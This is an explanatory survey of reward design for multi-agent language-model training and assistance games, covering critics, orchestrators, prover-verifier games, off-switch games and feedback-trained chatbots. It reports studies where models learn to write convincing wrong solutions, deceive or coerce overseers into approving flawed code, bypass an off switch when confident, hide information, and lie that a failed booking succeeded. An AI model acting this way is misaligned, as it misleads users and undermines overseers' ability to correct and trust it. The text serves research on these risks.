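Suppose two agents write a program together, and agent A can tell agent B either to write code that works by itself or to leave the hard functions to A. With self-contained code, the program passes 80% of its tests, or 60% if the developer then deletes A's part. With dependent code, it passes 70%, or none without A's part. A's difference reward is the pass rate with A minus the pass rate without A. If the developer calculates the rate without A by deleting A's part and keeping B's code as written, A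 earns 0.2 for the self-contained program and 0.7 for the dependent one, which is worse. If the developer instead reruns B from the start with no message from A, and B alone passes 50%, A earns 0.3 for the self-contained program and 0.2 for the dependent one.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that such reruns are practical for language models because developers can resume from an earlier point in the agents' text, leaving out one agent's message. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a team of two, in which a Thinker reasons about a maths problem and a Solver reads the reasoning and answers. The Thinker's reward is the score of that answer minus the Solver's score when it works alone. On 500 problems, this reward gave higher accuracy than a team reward for all four models in the main comparison, by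 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a small set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%.

Li and colleagues argue that their reward discourages free-riding, since a Thinker whose message changes nothing earns nothing. But their reward subtracts a fixed baseline, the Solver's score when it works alone, so the team reward didn't favour useless messages on average either. The benefit they can expect is less noise, which fits the small and uneven gains.

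A team reward can also leave one agent doing most of the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system in which one model plans and another carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model had much less effect on the solution than the planner did. Prompting the agents not to give trivial replies only partly fixed this. The planner substitutes for the reasoning model, and the main harm in this case is that the second model is wasted.

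### An orchestrator rewarded for delegating

An *orchestrator* is a model that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other models, its sub-agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes how it trained one in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The reward has three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (rate at which they finish their subtasks)

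If only the task result were rewarded, the orchestrator could end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot's researchers call serial collapse. They added the reward for starting sub-agents to prevent this. But an orchestrator can get that reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, so they also rewarded finished subtasks. An orchestrator could presumably still get the reward for finished subtasks by assigning trivial ones, much as a tutor can raise its reward by asking trivial questions. The researchers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the task result counted.

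They also limited the time a task could take, and measured that time so that extra sub-agents help only if they share the work. For each stage, they counted the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a job takes 30 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to split it evenly among three sub-agents, the count is 11. If it uses one step to give the whole job to one sub-agent and start twenty others on trivial tasks, the count is 31.

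Moonshot's researchers kept the sub-agents' weights fixed because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent worked. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes another orchestrator trained with fixed sub-agents. Its reward subtracts the cost of running them, which directly discourages useless delegation.

Moonshot reports that accuracy and the number of parallel sub-agents rose together during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model tested, but that Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, gained the most speed from parallel work. Kimi K2.5 may have kept a tendency to start sub-agents from early training,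 but the test can't show whether the reward caused it.

### Advisors that learn how another model responds

Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights, so customers can't train it further. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model to write advice for the larger one, which they call the student. The advisor's reward depends on the student's final output.

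| Task and student | Student alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations correct (GPT-4.1 mini) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software issues resolved (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Average steps per software issue (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation score, out of 100 (GPT-4o mini) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

The software task shows that an advisor can easily raise one part of a reward while lowering another. Even the untrained advisor made the student work faster, as the researchers wanted, but the student then resolved fewer issues. Training the advisor on a reward for both correctness and speed restored the original success rate and kept most of the time saved.

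In the tax task, the student made its own attempt before reading the advice and revising its answer, as a guard against bad advice. Accuracy still fell by 12.8 points with the untrained advisor, so this safeguard wasn't enough on its own. The test had only 25 tax cases, so all of its figures are rough.

The reward is the same whether the student succeeds by using advice or by copying a finished answer. Copying can't fully explain the results on the tax task, because the stronger GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% with the same advisor that brought GPT-4.1 mini to 76.8%. If both students had only copied, they would have scored about the same.

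In other tasks, the advisor learned individual users' hidden preferences from scores alone. In one test, each user preferred reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. The advised student scored 0.94 out of 1, higher than when its prompt included every user's preference. The advice worked slightly less well on GPT-5, and Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the advice being tailored to GPT-4o mini.

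### Critics rewarded for another model's revision

A critic model comments on another model's answer, and the other model then revises it. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model that writes the programs stays fixed. On a set of competitive programming problems, that model solved 7.88% without a critic, 11.76% after one round with the trained critic and 16.24% after five rounds.

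A critic can also lead the other model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. After Xie and colleagues first trained their critic on example critiques, its comments turned 3.52% of programs from wrong to right and 3.03% from right to wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures to 4.73% and 0.85%. On a different set of problems, the trained critic increased the share of programs that ran out of time from 10.54% to 16.61%, although more programs passed overall.

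Rewarding the revision doesn't always produce such a careful critic. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards on school maths problems:

- whether the revised answer is correct
- whether the revised answer is correct, minus whether the original was
- 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it encouraged the other model to keep its answers, including wrong ones. They probably had similar effects because the correctness of the original answer is a fixed baseline. The reward of 1 and 0.2 made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk.

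A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones could end up always recommending that the answer be kept or always urging a change, depending on the reward. Suppose 70% of the original answers are right, and urging a change fixes half of the wrong ones but spoils 30% of the right ones. If the critic always recommends keeping the answer, 70% of the final answers are right. If it always urges a change, 49% stay right and 15% are fixed, for a total of 64%, so the first reward favours keeping. The third reward favours urging a change, which earns 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.15, or about 0.25, compared with 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, for keeping.

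To fix this, Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In a second stage, they added the reward for a correct revision, kept the reward for correct judgement, and penalised the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for critics of web pages, where staged training worked better than using either reward alone or mixing both from the start. *ReCrit* (2026) instead changes the reward, with the largest penalty for turning a right answer wrong.

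### Provers rewarded for convincing a verifier

A helper's reward can also depend on another model's judgement. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

When the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers ended each round of this training once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. When the prover was rewarded only for correct answers, it solved many problems, but its solutions became so hard to follow that human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each, judged them more slowly and less accurately than before.

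To fix this, the researchers trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover had to write convincing wrong ones. A solution that scored above the average for its problem earned a reward if it was correct or incorrect as the role required, and a penalty if it wasn't. Any other solution received −1. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest ones from both roles, so that it learned to catch tricks that had worked before.

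Later verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the researchers' three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of that power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth and last round.

Over successive rounds, the human contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as solutions from before training, and many more of them were correct, though fewer than when the prover was rewarded only for correct answers. The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, but it suggests that a prover trained to mislead a small model can also learn to mislead people.

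### Persuasion, deception and coercion between agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues measured how well current models can influence each other. They prompted one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another and compared the outcomes with runs without that instruction. They did not train either agent or test rewards for another agent's success.

In three of the five settings, the influencer needed an overseer to approve something the overseer had reason to reject: a plan that raised data-protection problems, code with a security flaw, or a report that didn't follow its registered method. In a fourth, two agents arranged a meeting for their users, and the influencer tried to get the time its user preferred. Without the instruction, it got that time in 2.7% of runs.

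| Instruction to the influencer | Rise in overseer's approval rate (percentage points) | Preferred meeting time won | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Approval rose partly because the design let the influencer keep trying after a rejection, while runs without the instruction ended at the overseer's first decision. The coercion runs in the meeting task also had fewer turns, which may have left more of them without an agreement. In the fifth setting, persuasion raised by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which another agent changed the direction of its safety research.

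Overseers resisted open threats better than lies. When they rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time. The persuasion prompt forbade false claims, but influencers still made them in 57% of persuasion runs with overseers, compared with 3.5% of runs without an instruction to influence. So a developer who trains a helper on another agent's approval can't rely on a prompt to keep it honest. The experiments didn't test whether such training would make deception more common.

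Steering a model that has no interests of its own causes harm only through what people do with the result. Asawa and colleagues scored the student's tax calculation against the correct figure, so the advisor could increase its reward only by making the calculation more accurate. If they had scored the size of the refund, the advisor could have increased its reward by steering the student toward false claims, for which the taxpayer would have been responsible.

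Steering is more dangerous when people rely on the steered model to protect their interests. An overseer that approves flawed code puts the software's users at risk, and a scheduling agent that believes a lie gives its user a worse meeting time. In such cases, a developer can reward the helper when the other model judges correctly instead of when it agrees with the helper, but the developer then needs an independent way to know the right judgement. Kirchner and colleagues had a known answer for every maths problem, and they expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

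## Assistance games: a robot rewarded with the human's own reward

The tutors, advisors and critics described so far were rewarded on measures that developers had chosen, such as a solve rate or a passed test. Training sometimes raised those measures in ways nobody wanted. In an *assistance game*, the helper, usually called the robot, instead receives the same reward as the person it helps. Only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the robot has to work it out.

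*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard form of a game in which a robot and a person share the person's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning means watching someone act and inferring what reward they are pursuing. As a way to build a helpful robot, it has two flaws. A robot that watched people get coffee in the morning and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot well how to make it. Sharing one reward fixes both flaws, because the robot then gains when the person gets coffee, and the person has a reason to slow down and teach.

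### One reward that only the human knows

Formally, an assistance game has these parts:

- a set of world states
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and that only the human observes
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive
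- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and the value of θ. At every step the human and the robot both act, and each sees what the other did. The robot starts from the known probabilities for θ and revises them as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, under the best pair of policies, the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ.

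In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each item, worth 1.00. But from two paperclips the robot can infer only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Teaching and learning both increase the shared reward, although the game doesn't reward either separately.

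Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to ask what the human wants. If the robot thinks the human is equally likely to care only about paperclips or only about staples, its best choice without asking is to make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it knew which the human wanted, it could make 90 of that kind, so asking can raise its expected reward by up to 40. A robot that is already sure of the answer has no such reason to ask, because it expects to gain nothing.

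Unless θ also covers who does the work, a paperclip is worth the same whoever makes it, so the shared reward allows the robot to do the human's work for them. If a person wants to learn to cook, their θ makes a meal they cook themselves worth more than one the robot cooks. A robot that takes over the cooking has then made a mistake about θ, and the game gives it a reason to find that out. But it can only find out if its designers included such wishes among the possible values of θ.

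### When the robot should let the person switch it off

The same reasoning can lead a robot to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering one action. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

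Suppose the action is worth +20 or −10 to the human, with equal chance, and only the human knows which. Acting without asking is worth 5 on average. A human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking is worth half of 20, or 10. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth less. Half the time the action is good and the human allows it with probability 1 − e, which contributes 10 − 10e. Half the time it is bad and the human allows it with probability e, which contributes −5e. Asking is therefore worth 10 − 15e, which is less than 5 when e exceeds one third.

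The robot tolerates fewer errors as it becomes surer that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +20 | Acting at once | Asking | Stops asking when e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 − 15e | 33% |
| 70% | 11 | 14 − 17e | 18% |
| 90% | 17 | 18 − 19e | 5% |
| 100% | 20 | 20 − 20e | 0% |

A robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance that the human errs is a reason to bypass them. If the robot thinks the action is probably bad, with only a 20% chance of +20, then once the human's error rate e exceeds one third, it switches itself off instead of asking.

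Real people err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. With β at 20, this human would block the good action 27% of the time and allow the bad one 38% of the time. Asking would still be worth 5.4, slightly more than acting. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, its gain from asking is the difference of two terms:

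gain = (variance of the belief) × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of value) − (size of the expected value) × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the switch were triggered at random. In the example, if the human tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch, asking is worth 2.5, and the robot does better to act without asking.

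Beyond the threshold, the robot decides instead of the person. This is substitution, and the person's own reward justifies it, because at an error rate of 40% the person gets a reward of 5 if the robot decides and 4 if they decide themselves. In some cases this is plainly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

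The robot bases this calculation on its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 40%. It acts alone and earns 5 when asking would have earned 8.5. A robot that is wrongly certain that an action is good does more damage, because it bypasses the person in the cases where they would have stopped it. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because a very unsure robot proposes poor actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which nature moves first and sets the action's value. It describes the same balance, in which too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to defer to an irrational human and too little makes the robot useless.

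Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Suppose the robot could find out the action's value another way, but doing so would reduce its reward by 1. It would then earn 9 by disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding, which is more than it would earn by asking a human who errs more than about 7% of the time.

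One could reply that the person may value having the final say. If that were worth 2 to them, asking would be worth 12 − 15e. The robot would then keep asking at higher error rates, but it would still stop once the rate reached 47%. Some later proposals instead reward a person's control over events directly, without first inferring the person's goal.

### A robot that no move can correct

A robot can leave its off switch alone and still be impossible to correct in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, so the next block can go in either place.

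The robot assumes that people place blocks as they would if building alone. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially assigns A a probability of 25% and B 75%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. It still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top, which completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person cannot prevent the wrong shape.

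The solution is for the robot to reason about how a person who understood it would behave. If such a person wanted B, they would put the block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies in games where every goal has its own distinguishing action.

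Earlier researchers had doubted that robots should interpret people's actions this way, since not everyone acts with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted B but put a block at the side without thinking would get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate, the robot at least responds to what the person does. Anyone who learns how the robot interprets their actions therefore gains more control.

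### Rigging what the robot learns

The standard assistance game assumes that chance sets θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, before the robot acts, so the robot cannot steer the human by changing θ. But a robot has to learn θ from something, such as the person's answers or corrections, and a designer may simply program it to adopt whatever the person says as its reward function. The robot can then affect which reward function it ends up with by influencing what the person says.

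*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as their own goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 by the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns only 1 by the doctor's. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can therefore earn 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father. The child is then choosing the goal they are supposed to be learning. If asking the mother also reduced the reward by 1 whatever the goal, the child would still ask her, for a total of 9, although asking her would then be worse by both reward functions.

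A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy changes the reward function it can expect to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't affect. For example, if a child's parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on, asking either parent reveals such a fact.

A process can be unsafe even if it isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process isn't riggable. But an agent that swaps earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

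Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard. The counterfactual agent pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it actually went to her.

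| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Standard agent's reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking a question whose answer it can predict. Its reward function is an even mixture of the two goals until it asks, so the money is worth 5, but the money would be worth nothing once the agent heard "doctor".

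The counterfactual remedy is like telling a robot to pursue the goal that someone would have written down an hour from now if nobody had turned the robot on. The robot can still interfere with the real note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would have written. However, designers have to define this hypothetical precisely and in advance, which is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process to be riggable if people can revise it while the robot is running, and people usually want that ability.

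A robot that reasons as the assistance game prescribes has less incentive to steer a person's answers, because it treats an answer as evidence about θ and not as θ itself. If it knows that it talked someone into saying "banker", it learns little from the answer and gains nothing by the persuasion. This protection depends on how accurately the robot models people's responses to pressure.

### Assistance when preferences can change

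People also change their minds about what they want, sometimes because of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model in which this can happen. In it, θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge events. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by one θ and bad by another. The AI's actions affect the probabilities of both the next world state and the next θ. If no policy is best by every θ the person could reach, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

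Two of their examples show how hard the choice is. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob as he is now scores this at −100, but as a believer he would score each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total is −100 after the first exposure, zero after the second, and positive from the third on. The second example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he is.

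The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues found wanting differ in which preferences they use and in what goes wrong.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Turns Bob into a believer |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
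| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't credit the AI for helping someone reach better preferences, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Prevents planning, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
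| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still push Derek |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could hold, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Derek's case shows that an AI can have a reason to change someone's preferences even if it ignores the changes. The policy that scores best by his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one. His preferences change as a side effect, which the score doesn't count.

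Planning fewer steps ahead, as MONA's agents do, helps in some cases. For example, an AI that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But an AI that plans only one step ahead can choose something that pleases a person now and disappoints them later, which an AI that planned further ahead would avoid.

A better formula probably can't settle Bob's case, because the same numbers can describe a very different situation. Suppose the −100 is a child's dislike of the first music lesson and the +100 is the pleasure of someone who has learned to play. Many people would then want the AI to go ahead. The judgement depends on facts about conspiracy theories and music that the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to judge such cases.

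Recent mathematical work on assistance games has to limit how the human's preferences can change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds. The human's preference can differ from round to round, but it cannot depend on anything that happened in earlier rounds. In each round the human acts, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference, responds, and then sees the reward.

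They compare the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies for the whole sequence of preferences. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% of it (exactly 1 − 1/e, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718...), minus a shortfall. Over T rounds the shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing a change of policy, the total shortfall grows more slowly, at about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless problems that most computer scientists think are hard turn out to be easy. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes policy, which real users won't do. When preferences do react to earlier rounds, as Bob's do, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn.

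### Why a perfectly aligned assistant may hide information

An assistant that shares the person's reward isn't always open with them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each player sees only part of the world.

In the simplest case, the shared reward encourages openness. An assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, while an assistant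 that depends on the human's approval can gain by hiding them.

An assistant that can't tell the user what it knows may do better by hiding information. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If two of the five versions work, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other three from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, the assistant hides information in this way in every optimal pair of policies.

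The shorter list can carry more information than the full one, because a user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions can tell from the list which ones work. Shortening the list can therefore help the user without contradicting the standard result that extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker. When the definition of hiding takes the assistant's whole policy into account, some optimal pair of policies never hides anything. The assistant also has no need to shorten the list if it can tell the user which versions work.

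An assistant can also hide information to find out what a person wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two machines in a computing cluster. They care a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors and only a little about which company made its ordinary processors. Neither machine has graphics processors, so the user's choice from an honest list would reveal only the weak preference. The assistant can falsely list one machine as having graphics processors, see which the user picks, and use the answer when it later schedules jobs for them. Letting the user state their preference is better. Emmons and colleagues prove that messages in both directions remove the need for such tricks, but they point out that communicating takes people's time and that the two sides may misunderstand each other.

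Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information, and conversation doesn't remove this one. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal chance, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so the user expects it to be worth 4. Suppose also that the user makes more mistakes when the options look closer in value, following the formula from the off-switch game with β = 1. The user's average reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a user who knows the difference is only 1 often chooses wrongly. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

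Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Users of real systems rarely know the policy. When the assistant misdescribes one of the two machines the user is choosing between, it steers the user covertly, even though it does so to serve them better later.

Hiding can also keep the human from learning things that only they could observe. Emmons and colleagues modelled this with products whose value was the sum of two parts, one visible to the assistant and one to the human. When the assistant hid a product, it conveyed its own low opinion of the product but prevented the human from seeing the other part. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

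### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about θ quickly requires too much computation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block gives both of them +1, and each incorrect one −1, whoever does it.

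PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, failed to train an assistant that could help a simulated human build a house. The assistant's reward was noisy because it depended on the human's moves as well as its own. The clearest early signal was that placing blocks was usually a mistake, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. To reduce the noise, the researchers tried rewarding it only for its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can make the moves itself. Under the shared reward, it gains nothing by placing a block that the human was about to place correctly. Even when it was rewarded only for its own moves and given an extra training signal for correct blocks, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

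AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict four things: which moves look promising, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each place, and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose a move. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

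The simulated human matters because the assistant learns to help whoever it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. The ones that simply maximised reward built far faster than real people, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42%. The ones that copied recordings of five people predicted individual moves well but finished at most 18%. One that combined copying and planning finished 44%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. They compared that assistant with two others, trained in ways that resembled common methods for training language models. One predicted what a human builder would do next, and the other also learned to copy an expert human assistant.

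| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied, and they did not know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

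The assistant did a quarter of the work for the participants, which was the help they wanted because their task was to get a house built. Each participant had a fixed blueprint, so the experiment couldn't have detected the assistant steering their goals. It is good evidence that assistance games can work with many possible goals, but it didn't test people who are still deciding what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. A simulated user would get a task description hidden from the assistant, and the two would talk over several turns. Another model that had read the description would judge whether the task was done. The judge would still give a low reward to an assistant that fooled the user, and an assistant that was unsure of the task would have a reason to ask. This works in training because the developer wrote the task description. In a real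 conversation, only the user knows what they want, so the developer has to rely on what the user reveals.

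## Chatbots rewarded by the user's approval

When developers can't know what a user wanted, they can use the user's approval as a stand-in for success. They can track whether the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, adds a heart to a reply or comes back the next day. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is free to collect, so a company can keep training without paying annotators. Using it also suits the company's commercial interests and lets the chatbot adapt to each user. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

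Approval can differ from success in two ways. The user may wrongly believe they succeeded, like someone who can't test the program a chatbot wrote and approves of it although it fails. The chatbot can also steer the user into approving, as in the earlier programming example, where the person who was talked into an easier goal would sincerely click thumbs-up. Seeing test results would correct the first user's rating but wouldn't change the second user's, because the easier program passes.

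### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in four simulated settings in which they expected approval to reward harmful behaviour.

| Setting | What tended to win approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking assistant | Not admitting that a booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to put the user off the trip |
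| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The booking assistant's reservation tool returned an error. Users could see the conversation but not the tool, so they couldn't tell whether the booking had worked. They tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to lie about the booking, to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

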